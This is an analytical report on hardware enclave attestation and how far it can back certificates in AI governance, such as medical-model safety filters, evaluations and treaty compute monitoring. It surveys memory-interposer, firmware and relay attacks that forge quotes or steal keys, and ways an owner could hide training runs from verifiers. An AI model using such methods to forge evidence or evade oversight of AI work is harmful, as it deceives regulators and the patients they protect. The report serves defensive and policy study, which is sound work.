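Researchers disclosed the WireTap attack in September 2025. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, the equipment cost less than $1,000 and the attack took under 45 minutes. It produced a key that could sign false SGX quotes, which Intel's verification software accepted. The researchers used a false quote to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret that protects its data.

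WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, extended the attack to DDR5. Intel lists fourth-generation Xeon, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Earlier research had put the cost of such an attack setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the essay.

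Intel certifies a platform key on each machine, which in turn certifies the attestation key, ak. Chuang and colleagues extracted the platform key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best rating Intel's verification gives. They could then create their own ak and sign any SGX or TDX quote on an ordinary computer. They forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it verified as "UpToDate".

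The team also attacked AMD's newest servers, which have a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. The feature doesn't stop a device on the memory connection from reading it, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine. The keys belonged to that program, not to AMD's attestation system. For the medical service, the equivalent would be sk, the private key that F's enclave uses to sign certificates.

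In another test, the team took a key directly from a Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without attacking the quoting enclave. Protecting the attestation key alone would therefore not be enough. A key broker that gives the same signing key to many machines has a similar weakness.

### The effect on GPU attestation

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, although the researchers didn't steal an Nvidia key. They presented a genuine attestation from another computer's GPU as their own, then ran the work without any enclave protection.

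The verifier's only evidence that the processor and GPU are connected is the processor's attestation quote, which the researchers could forge. PAL\*M and KNOX both pair Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100, so someone with a stolen Intel key could also forge their evaluation results or action records.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on applications built with dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TDX. One was a chat interface for a language model. Its users would have seen valid attestation for both chips while the operator could read everything they typed.

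### Putting old data back

Battering RAM and DDRop exploit the lack of a freshness check. Their devices interfere with memory traffic instead of just watching it.

Battering RAM (2025) uses a device that costs about $50 to make two memory addresses lead to the same place, so that data written to one appears at the other. According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel and AMD processors check for such overlaps at start-up, but the device can create them later. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the researchers recovered data from an SGX enclave and made AMD's security processor attest a virtual machine with a back door as legitimate. The attack works on DDR4 servers and doesn't directly apply to DDR5 or TDX.

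In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a device that discards selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159 per device when bought for ten devices, not counting research and assembly. Earlier DDR5 devices of this kind, called interposers, were easier to notice because they were bulky and had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. An attacker who controls the host's software needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else remotely.

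On TDX, the researchers forged quotes differently from TEE.fail, by starting their own virtual machine and replacing its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The genuine processor then signed a report containing the false measurement. In the medical example, the developer could run a program that signs anything it is given, and the quote would show the approved measurement of F.

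An attacker could also switch on debug mode in someone else's virtual machine, which lets the host read the machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The victim's attestation quote stayed the same, so neither the virtual machine nor a remote verifier would have detected the attack.

Intel's stronger mode, which checks memory integrity cryptographically, prevents this attack on other people's virtual machines, but it doesn't prevent attackers from forging the measurement of their own. A cloud customer mainly needs its virtual machine protected from others, but a regulator also has to worry about forged measurements, because the medical developer would be forging evidence about its own machine.

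SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP and that no simple software patch is feasible. The researchers have published the device's design, so others can build it without repeating the research. Intel and AMD regard the attack, like those using earlier interposers, as outside what they promise their products will stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail.

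### Forging AMD reports without touching the server

Software attacks matter even when a trusted cloud provider controls physical access to the servers, because a dishonest administrator can carry them out without touching the hardware. Several have affected AMD's enclaves since 2025.

In early 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode signatures. The processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but the flaw let an administrator load altered microcode. This put the secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines at risk, because a program's measurement would stay the same while the processor ran it differently. AMD released updates to fix the check.

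*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes a more direct attack on attestation. It assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware but has no physical access. AMD tells customers not to trust either component, so the attack falls within the threats SEV-SNP is meant to withstand.

The attack targets a table that records who owns each page of memory and who may change it. AMD's security processor fills in this table at start-up. The processor relied on settings that direct memory traffic inside the chip, but it didn't check that the start-up firmware had locked them, so malicious firmware could leave the table without its protections while the processor reported a successful start.

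The researchers could then replace a virtual machine's recorded measurement, and succeeded every time. They also switched on debug mode after attestation, which let them read and change the virtual machine's memory. Switching it on took about 1.6 milliseconds and an average of 1.97 attempts across 1,006 trials. The victim couldn't detect the failed attempts.

Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation. AMD's advisory for CVE-2025-54510 also lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

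Another attack on the same table followed in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes a separate flaw that again lets the host read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Enabling debug mode worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server usually has. AMD's fix for Fabricked doesn't address Mior. RMPocalypse, an attack from 2025, also corrupted this table, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the latest patch has closed every route to it.

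| Attack | Year | Access needed | Protection that failed | What it yielded | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Software on the host | Isolation of cached data | SGX attestation keys | Intel updates |
| Plundervolt | 2019 | Control of the host | Correct calculation at low voltage | Encryption keys from SGX enclaves | Intel updates |
| SGAxe | 2020 | Software on the host | Isolation of cached data | SGX attestation keys from a trusted machine | Intel updates |
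| EntrySign | 2025 | Administrator rights on the host | Signature check on AMD microcode | Control over how the processor runs programs | AMD updates |
| WireTap | 2025 | Physical access and control of the host, DDR4 | Memory encryption (equal data looks equal) | An SGX key and forged quotes | No update possible |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access and control of the host, DDR4 | Memory encryption (no freshness check) | SGX data and forged SEV-SNP reports | No update possible |
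| TEE.fail | 2025 | Physical access and control of the host, DDR5 | Memory encryption (equal data looks equal) | An Intel platform key, forged SGX and TDX quotes, and keys from SEV-SNP programs | No update possible |
| StackWarp | 2026 | Control of the host | Isolation of a processor speed-up feature | Control of programs in SEV-SNP, and a private key | AMD updates |
| Fabricked | 2026 | Control of the host and its start-up firmware | AMD's check on memory settings | Access to SEV-SNP memory and forged reports | AMD updates |
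| DDRop | 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host, DDR5 | Memory encryption (no freshness check) | Access to TDX memory and forged quotes, with a smaller effect on SEV-SNP | No simple software fix |
| Mior | 2026 | Control of the host, its start-up firmware and an attached device | Set-up of AMD's memory-ownership table | Access to SEV-SNP memory and forged reports | AMD updates, with platform firmware planned for December |
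| Skyfall | 2026 | Control of the host | Clearing of cached data | Secrets from SEV-SNP virtual machines | AMD updates, with platform firmware planned for November |

### Breaches of secrecy and breaches of integrity

An attacker can breach an enclave's secrecy by reading data it should hide, or its integrity by changing its data or program. A certificate for the claim "F checked this answer" depends mainly on integrity, because the claim is false if someone has altered F. But it also depends on keeping ak and sk secret.

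*SKYFALL* describes a read-only attack that exploits CVE-2026-40671, a flaw that leaves parts of a virtual machine's state where the host can recover them. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they made the test easier by changing its operating system to pause at the right moment. The Hacker News reports that they believe a real attacker could do the same without that change.

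If such an attack exposed only patients' questions, it would seriously breach their privacy, but F's certificates would still be accurate. If it exposed sk or ak, the attacker could forge certificates for answers that F never received.

Tampering with a program in an enclave can also expose its secrets. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts a program inside a confidential virtual machine without first reading its memory. The attacker can take over the program or make it produce a faulty signature, then calculate the private key from that signature. One faulty signature was enough for RSA-2048, a common type of key. An enclave that signs every medical answer would give the attacker many opportunities. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity, but a regulator should treat any flaw that exposes a signing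 key as more serious than that.

Reading an enclave's memory and changing it have different consequences for evaluations. If someone reads the memory during a confidential test, they learn the developer's weights or the auditor's questions, and no patch can make those secret again, though the score may still be correct. If someone changes the memory, the score may be wrong even if both secrets are safe, but the auditor can repeat the test on a sound machine.

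### What one stolen attestation key can certify

Someone who has ak can choose every claim in a quote. They can copy F's published measurement, put in the hash of a public key they created on a laptop, claim the newest firmware, and include whatever nonce the verifier sends.

This forged quote passes all 11 checks in the verification table. The signature traces back to the chip maker, the firmware and measurement look right, the nonce is fresh, and the public key matches. The remaining checks concern the certificate itself, which the forger can fill in correctly and sign with the matching private key. Asking for a new quote every minute wouldn't help, because the forger can produce them that often.

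Because measurements are usually public, someone who steals one server's key can use it to forge certificates for work supposedly done on other servers. The same key could certify a medical filter, a safety evaluation and an agent's action record on the same day, and verifiers that accept any genuine machine from that chip maker would accept all three. The thief could also be someone other than the medical developer. For example, a criminal who bought one suitable server could imitate F's enclave and persuade a hospital to send it patients' questions.

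DDRop, Fabricked and Mior are more restricted because they make a particular machine sign a false report, so the attacker needs that machine each time a verifier asks for a new quote. But between quotes, the attacker can sign any number of false certificates on another computer, because the verifier has already accepted pk on the basis of the false quote. Requesting quotes more often would force the attacker to keep the compromised machine available, but would not reveal the forgery.

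Requiring signatures from two vendors' enclaves offers some protection against a single stolen key, but less if the same person has both servers and a memory interposer. Chuang and colleagues forged Intel quotes and extracted a program's signing keys from an AMD enclave, so someone who owns both machines might be able to produce both signatures.

### Revoking keys and repairing machines

When a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate for that key. Safeheron's *APAC Institutional Digital Asset Compliance Is Largely Clear* describes Intel's certificate chain, in which a root authority certifies two lower authorities that issue a certificate for each platform. Intel can therefore revoke one platform's certificate without affecting other servers. Verifiers have to download the revocation list regularly, since a forged quote will still pass if they use an old copy.

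Detecting the theft is harder, because a forged quote contains the same platform certificate as a genuine one. The regulator might notice if quotes from one platform showed two firmware versions at the same time, but a careful forger would copy the real machine's version.

For a flaw that an update can fix, the vendors don't have to identify every victim. On Intel and AMD servers, the platform's key depends on the firmware version:

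k_v = KDF(s, v)

Here, s is a secret in the chip and KDF is a one-way function that derives keys. If version 4 corrects version 3, someone who stole k₃ can't compute k₄ without s. Verifiers then reject version 3, which makes the stolen key useless. The industry calls this TCB (trusted computing base) recovery. It fails if the attacker obtained s or can steal k₄ through another flaw.

Recovery is often slow. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers in order to install the fix, even though the providers are the potential attackers. For Mior, AMD lists one firmware update from August 2026 but didn't plan to give server makers the platform update until December, a month after the attack became public. During such a gap, the regulator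 must either reject many honest services or accept certificates that may be forged.

This kind of recovery doesn't work against TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that microcode updates can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so anyone who repeated the attack after an update could extract the new key. The Ritual employee's essay concludes that the vulnerability will last for the life of the hardware.

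An owner can give an Intel platform a new identity through a factory reset. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the reset would invalidate any operator's endorsement of the old identity under a scheme Intel has published, though the tools for it haven't shipped yet. A reset would help an honest hospital that discovered a stranger had tampered with its server, but not against a developer that extracted the key from its own server, because the developer could keep using the old identity until verifiers stopped accepting it.

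### Certificates from before the discovery

Revocation also casts doubt on older certificates, because a thief who has ak can backdate a forgery. An independent record of the certificate's hash, such as an entry in a transparency log, removes this doubt only if it predates the theft. For example, if a thief steals ak on 10 April, the theft gives no reason to doubt a certificate logged on 3 March, but one logged on 20 April could be a forgery, whatever its date.

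Investigators usually do not know when the theft happened. If a stranger broke into a guarded data centre, entry records might narrow down the date. But if the medical developer has owned the server since January, the theft could have happened at any time since then, and a log entry from March proves very little. The log is most useful against outsiders and against thefts that investigators can date.

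A flaw such as Fabricked casts doubt on many machines at once, since someone may have found it before the researchers did. The firmware version in each old quote can help the regulator identify certificates from vulnerable machines, provided that the attack couldn't also falsify the version. The regulator still can't tell from the version which of those machines were attacked.

The regulator can ask the developer to repeat a model evaluation on corrected hardware if somebody kept the model and the test, but nobody can repeat a medical consultation from March. A hospital should therefore keep its own copy of each question and answer. The copy would prove what the service told the doctor, even if anyone investigating can no longer establish whether F checked the answer.

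## Can a genuine attestation vouch for the wrong machine?

Suppose a hospital connects to the medical service and asks for a quote before it sends any patient data. The request reaches an ordinary server, which passes it to a genuine enclave elsewhere and returns the enclave's quote as its own. The chip maker's signature is valid, the measurement matches filter F, and the nonce is fresh, so the hospital sends its patients' records to a machine that has no filter and can read them.

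This is a relay attack. Every signature is genuine, and the quote is true because F is running in an enclave, but the enclave is not on the machine at the other end of the connection.

The attack is possible because a quote identifies the software but not who is running it or where. It can also identify the processor, but the hospital has no list of who owns which processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by a Ritual employee, points out that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run it in a basement and get a TDX attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

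The damage depends on how the hospital uses the quote. If it checks one quote and then trusts everything that arrives over that connection, a relay defeats the filter. If it requires a certificate for each answer, signed with sk and covering the question, answer and nonce, the ordinary server can't produce one for an unfiltered answer. The patients' records still leak, but the certificates remain accurate. A certificate about a place, such as "this data centre runs only approved models", lacks this protection because a quote from a compliant machine in another building would look just as valid.

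### Relay and diversion

As early as 2018, *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* warned that a compromised machine could claim properties that belong to another machine under the attacker's control. It proposed putting the connection's public key in the quote to prevent this. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has since led several studies of whether such remedies work.

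Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, distinguishes relay from diversion. A relay attacker needs whatever ties the quote to the connection, which may be only a nonce. A diversion attacker controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The attacker redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to that machine. Diversion starts with a stolen key, like some of the forgeries described earlier, but it also exploits the client's failure to check whose machine it has reached.

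*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces this weakness to designs that send a quote in place of the server's usual certificate. The client then checks the software but not the server's identity, so an attacker can redirect the client to any server that runs the same software in an enclave. One compromised enclave could endanger every such connection. In an example from Sardar (2025), the cloud provider diverts the customer. The blog post *Move fast, make shit* explains that this is easy for a provider because it decides where each job runs and can send a chosen target to the compromised machine.

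### Seven ways to bind a quote to a connection

A client and server open a TLS connection by exchanging a few messages called the handshake. Each sends a public number and keeps a matching secret, and from these both compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. They derive encryption keys from it, first for the rest of the handshake and then for the application's data. Many attested TLS designs send the quote during the handshake, with a value in its free field that is supposed to tie the quote to that connection.

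Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven choices for that value:

| | Value in the quote | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number that a client sends in any TLS handshake | Meta's AI service, in its earlier design |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3 | An "early exporter", computed from the client's opening message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
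| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | A draft submitted to the IETF |

They used ProVerif, a program that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and looks for ways an attacker could misuse the messages. The property they wanted was, in simplified form:

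if the client accepts quote q in a session with secret x, and the server issued q in a session with secret y, then x = y

A relay breaks this rule because the attacker has one session with the hospital and another with the enclave. The researchers checked the rule at three levels, taking x and y to be first the shared secret, then the client's handshake key, then the client's application key. The application key matters most because it protects the patients' records, and binding at that level implies binding at the other two.

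None of the seven choices prevented relay attacks. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue that the quote has to be bound to a secret that only the two ends share. A nonce doesn't qualify, since an attacker in the middle can pass it on.

An attacker can defeat the first design just by forwarding the client's random number to a genuine enclave. Designs that include the server's public key are harder to attack because the attacker also needs the matching private key. An attacker might get the key through a hardware attack, a bug in the enclave's code, a set-up in which someone outside the enclave supplies the key, or poor random numbers. Sardar and colleagues mention a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though they don't claim that it exposed any particular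 service.

### The vulnerability record and the vendors' replies

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of the Cocos AI platform on both AMD and Intel hardware. An attacker can impersonate the attested service, but must first extract the connection's private key, through physical access or by inferring it from the processor's behaviour. No patch existed when the record appeared in March 2026, and the suggested precautions, such as updating firmware, only reduced the risk.

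Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding in their reply for Cocos AI, *TLS and TEEs*. They say their design is secure if the key never leaves the enclave, but shouldn't depend entirely on that assumption. Cocos AI creates a new key for each connection, which gives a thief little time to use it. They also note that Trail of Bits, which audited Meta's service without formal methods, didn't find the relay attack.

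In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic later announced a redesign that binds the quote to the handshake key. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated critical. According to one, its software could accept an AMD quote whose free field was empty. Accepting such a quote means failing to apply check 5 in the verification table, and no protocol design protects a verifier that skips that check.

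Other vendors have reacted too. Sardar and colleagues report that in July Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks, and that in September Privasys stopped using attestation during the handshake. The Consortium's demonstration code is now archived. Sardar and colleagues maintain that Contrast and Meta's AI service remain vulnerable.

They also compare severity scores, 7.5 out of 10 for CVE-2026-33697 against 5.9 for Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks, and the relay attack on Cocos AI needs a key that such an attack might supply. The number of products with the same flaw is stronger evidence.

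SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* presents the research as a problem for Europe's sovereign cloud plans. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* replies that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna is right about relay, because a better protocol can prevent it, but that protocol still wouldn't show the hospital who runs the machine.

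### The IETF's response

The IETF has a working group on this problem, SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF group to have formal analysis in its charter. SEAT has not yet produced a standard, and its participants disagree about when the server should send its quote.

Sardar and colleagues consider three drafts vulnerable. One was withdrawn in July. Another, on "early attestation", keeps the quote in the handshake but adds a way to attest again afterwards. They concede that the later attestation may prevent relay, but ask why anyone would then need the earlier one. They want developers to attest only after the handshake. They argue this in an individual draft, which does not represent the working group's position, and Sardar is also an author on a competing proposal. The vendors' own advisories are strong evidence of the vulnerability,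 but they don't show which replacement is best.

### Binding the quote to the session's own keys

After a handshake, both ends can compute exported keying material (EKM), a secret value that depends on that connection. Sardar proposes tying the quote to it. In simplified form, the free field would contain

H(EKM ‖ n)

where n is the hospital's nonce. Suppose the attacker's connection to the hospital has the EKM 417 and its connection to the enclave has 902. The enclave puts the hash for 902 into its quote, the hospital expects the hash for 417, and the check fails.

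This method adds no new company to the trusted parties, but the approved code must run its end of the connection inside the enclave and compute the EKM itself. If the host handled the encryption and supplied the EKM, it could give the enclave 417. The hospital must also wait for the quote before sending patient data, because the connection opens before attestation finishes. Sardar knows of no attack on attestation after the handshake, but a formal proof is still in progress.

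Sardar says the method also prevents diversion. That probably depends on keeping the server's ordinary certificate, since someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a quote containing any EKM. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which binds attestation to the current connection and leaves the service's certificate to establish identity. It requires no changes to existing applications. The researchers tested it on a confidential virtual machine with a Hygon processor.

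An ordinary certificate protects the hospital from strangers but not from the medical developer. The developer owns the service's web address and can obtain a valid certificate for any server, including one whose attestation key it has stolen.

### Registering the hardware

A regulator could keep a list of processors at approved sites and reject quotes from all others. A key stolen from a machine outside the list would then be useless. An attacker could still relay a quote from a listed machine, so the regulator also needs session binding.

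A verifier needs a source for the list of legitimate processor identifiers, and Sardar and colleagues report that IETF participants have asked how it would get one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares how cloud providers handle this. Only AWS can issue a Nitro attestation, so a valid one shows that AWS is the operator. Microsoft adds its own signature to show that a machine runs in Azure, but the TDX launch measurement there covers a layer of Microsoft's software, not the customer's operating system. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no equivalent signature when the essay appeared, although Confidential Space issues Google-signed tokens.

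With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator would sign a statement that it controls the platform with a given identifier, and the verifier would look for the same identifier in the quote. Smaller hosting companies could use this method on the same terms as large cloud providers. According to the essay, there is no known announced equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

This requires trusting the operator again, and a verifier must still check whether the building is guarded and whether the machine has stayed there. If the medical developer runs its own servers, it would be vouching for itself.

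### Proof of Cloud

Proof of Cloud replaces the operator's signature with witnesses. It comes from blockchain networks that want to let strangers contribute servers, and who therefore can't assume that each server sits in a guarded building. The plan has three levels:

1. People verify that specific hardware is under a particular provider's control.
2. A TPM provides cryptographic evidence linking the hardware to the running system, even if the hypervisor is malicious.
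3. Monitoring continues after the first check.

According to the essay, only the human witnesses are in operation. They have to verify each processor individually, which doesn't scale, and the planned public register had no interface that outsiders could search. Individual visits are less of a problem for a regulator that oversees a few dozen servers, and it could send its own inspectors instead of trusting anyone else's witnesses. But a visit doesn't show that nobody opened the server afterward.

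The networks' behaviour suggests that they don't fully trust a quote alone. According to the essay, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had further controls on who could join or added them. Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Azure without individual approval, because Microsoft vouches for them with its signature, while other machines need a place on a list or a vote.

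### Measuring distance by response time

A verifier can also estimate where a machine is without asking its operator. It sends a random number, the enclave signs it, and the verifier times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d is at most

d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the signing key less than 300 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers at known places narrow the area further. A cheat can delay its reply to seem more distant, but can't make itself seem closer.

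Reply time can usefully limit how far away the enclave might be only if the enclave answers quickly. Jin and colleagues' Nitro quotes took about 98 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to reach a machine 14,700 kilometres away and return. An ordinary signature takes 0.05 milliseconds and adds only 7.5 kilometres of uncertainty, so the enclave should sign with a key that an earlier quote has certified. Delays in cables and routers add much more uncertainty than the signature does, so an honest data centre may fail a strict limit.

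The verifier has to trust the servers that take the measurements, including their clocks and stated positions. The verifier also learns only where the key is. If the medical developer has stolen sk, it can put a copy on a laptop near the measuring server. Even if the key is secure, the GPU that runs the model could be elsewhere unless the approved code checks its connection too. A regulator might be able to use response times to confirm that an enclave is in the right country, but not to distinguish a guarded data centre from the building next door.

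## Do the certificates hold when the certified party owns the hardware?

Data centre guards protect an enclave only if they don't work for the company that wants the certificate. Cloud customers buy enclaves because they distrust the host, but in AI governance the host may be the company or state that the certificate describes.

The table compares three certified parties: the medical developer, here a start-up that rents servers; a large AI laboratory with its own data centre; and a state that has signed a treaty limiting AI training.

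| | Start-up renting servers | Laboratory with its own data centre | State under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the servers | The cloud provider | The laboratory | The state, through any company on its territory |
| Likely reason to cheat | To save on computing | To release a model sooner or hide a bad test result | To train a forbidden model |
| Influence over chip makers | None | Some, as a large customer | Legal power over its own, and spies in others |
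| Attacks to worry about | Software attacks, and keys stolen from servers bought elsewhere | Those, plus physical attacks on its own servers | All of those, plus back doors and stolen vendor keys |

For the start-up, a quote is fairly good evidence if the regulator accepts only machines that the cloud provider claims as its own. The laboratory could repeat the memory attacks on its own servers with equipment costing under $1,000. It might not, because an employee could report it and customers would leave, but these deterrents don't come from the chip, and they are weaker for a state.

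### An analysis of enclaves for treaty monitoring

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines the treaty case. Gloria Z wrote it during a fellowship with the technical governance team at MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

The analysis starts from private AI services such as Apple's and WhatsApp's, where a user's device checks the server's code before sending a message. An auditor could make the same check without reading anyone's messages. The approved code could require every request to pass a safety filter, and could log how much computing each job used. Gloria Z therefore argues that monitoring AI doesn't have to mean giving up privacy, contrary to a common assumption.

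These products assume that the host wants to cut corners to make money. A state might instead want to train a powerful model in secret, and it could tamper with a data centre before inspectors first arrive or pressure chip makers. Gloria Z judges today's enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" to such an adversary, and calls stealing keys with a memory interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit" for it.

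The analysis is nevertheless optimistic about most of the flaws. Years of testing can reduce software bugs and leaks, and reproducible builds and open chip designs mainly need money and political will. Two problems have no settled solution: proving that the declared work is all the work done, and trusting the chip makers that create and certify the keys.

Gloria Z recommends building on the commercial demand for private AI and moving towards open hardware, such as the OpenTitan security chip, whose design outsiders can inspect. Commercial demand will probably pay for only part of the work because, as Gloria Z concedes, a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state.

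Some readers who commented on the post feared that governments would turn privacy-preserving monitoring into ordinary surveillance or, like Stallman, objected that the technology takes control away from users. Another reader wanted stricter control, with new GPUs that run only centrally approved software. This reader also thought that a law making chip makers show their designs to outside experts in confidence would matter more than publishing the designs.

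The fear of surveillance is reasonable, because a program that sends suspicious conversations to a reviewer needs only a small update to send all of them. Attestation would reveal the update to anyone who read the new code, but couldn't stop a government with the power to approve it. Confidential inspection of chip designs could work for a national regulator, though rival states would each need to send their own experts.

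### Completeness

Suppose a state declares that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs runs only approved medical models. Gloria Z divides verifying such a declaration into accuracy (the listed jobs ran as described), adherence to policy (those jobs were allowed) and completeness (nothing else ran). Enclaves can help with the first two. They help much less with completeness, because each certificate covers only a job that ran, and no number of certificates can rule out other jobs.

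The state could hide work by running it on chips in an undeclared building, or by withholding the certificate for a forbidden job. It could also start a second confidential virtual machine on a declared server and run a different model there. The approved virtual machine can't detect the second one because the hardware isolates them from each other.

A small hidden share can be enough. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the state diverts 1% of them, the time to reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty, is

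t = 10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. The estimate assumes the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 290 days, which is still short enough to worry treaty partners.

### Workload certificates and permanent secure boot

Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips sign a "workload certificate" for every large job. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews but had no formal peer review. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller users would be exempt.

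The proposal depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with system software signed by an approved party. Unlike an enclave's quote, which covers one protected program, secure boot controls the software underneath everything on the chip. That software could handle each job as follows:

1. The owner loads the job with a declaration of whether it is training or inference and where the weights and data will be in memory.
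2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with how data actually moves. An owner might otherwise disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output.
3. It checks that the model meets the rules, for instance by running safety tests, or signs a record for later testing.
4. It signs a certificate for the job.

The owner must not be able to turn secure boot off between inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that removes the option to disable it, though they note that manufacturers' earlier attempts had exploitable flaws. A chip could also keep a counter that rises whenever it runs without approved firmware. Other options are surprise queries that only the approved firmware could answer quickly enough, and electricity meters that show whether the chip has run continuously.

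Even then, the owner could withhold a certificate after the chip has signed it. The paper offers four ways to detect this:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Stored count | The chip counts its certificates and signs the total. If the count is 503 and the owner presents 500, three are missing. |
| Continuous power | The chip keeps its records in memory. It returns a password that the verifier supplied at start-up, which proves that it has never restarted. |
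| Computing totals | Each certificate states how much computing the job used. The sum must match what the declared chips could have done. |
| Expiring licences | The chip limits its own functions unless it receives confirmation that its recent certificates have arrived. |

Totals of computing use would have to be very precise to reveal a hidden project. In 30 days, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours, and the hidden project in the earlier calculation would use 72,000 of them, or 1%. An honest data centre could easily lose more than that to repairs and idle time. An owner could also pad the total by declaring useless calculations that it never runs.

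None of this covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about. For those, Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images, whistleblowers, national intelligence and tracking chips from the factory onwards. Chips that don't work without a licence would also help, but only after somebody had found the older chips and the factories able to make unlicensed ones.

Secure boot also has the enclave's main weakness, because the owner holds the chip that does the checking. An owner who extracts the chip's signing key can sign any count or total. Baker and colleagues expect current AI chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million GPUs, roughly the number Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Reliably identifying the weights and data in a running job is also an open research problem.

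### Seals and inspections

A cheaper way to protect existing chips is to make tampering visible. Baker and colleagues suggest sealed server enclosures and tamper-evident cameras, with inspectors checking a random sample. If the owner has tampered with k of N servers and inspectors open s of them, the chance that they miss every one is about

(1 − s/N)ᵏ

Random inspections are much better at finding a large hidden project than at finding a stolen key. If inspectors open 100 of 1,000 servers at random, they have only about a 0.5% chance of missing every tampered server when the owner has tampered with 50. The chance rises to 90% when the owner has tampered with only one, and one stolen attestation key is enough to forge quotes.

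A regulator that registers every processor could limit the damage by rejecting certificates from a single key that claim more work than one server can do. This would make it harder for a state to account for thousands of GPUs with one key. But the medical developer's filter may need only one or two servers, so one key could sign certificates for the whole service.

Seals also need to go on at the factory or under supervision. An owner who had the server alone for a night before inspectors sealed it may already have extracted the key, and the seal would then protect a compromised machine. The verifier must also trust the inspectors, while the owner will worry that they are spies, but Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have worked under constant escort for decades.

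### Several suppliers and purpose-built hardware

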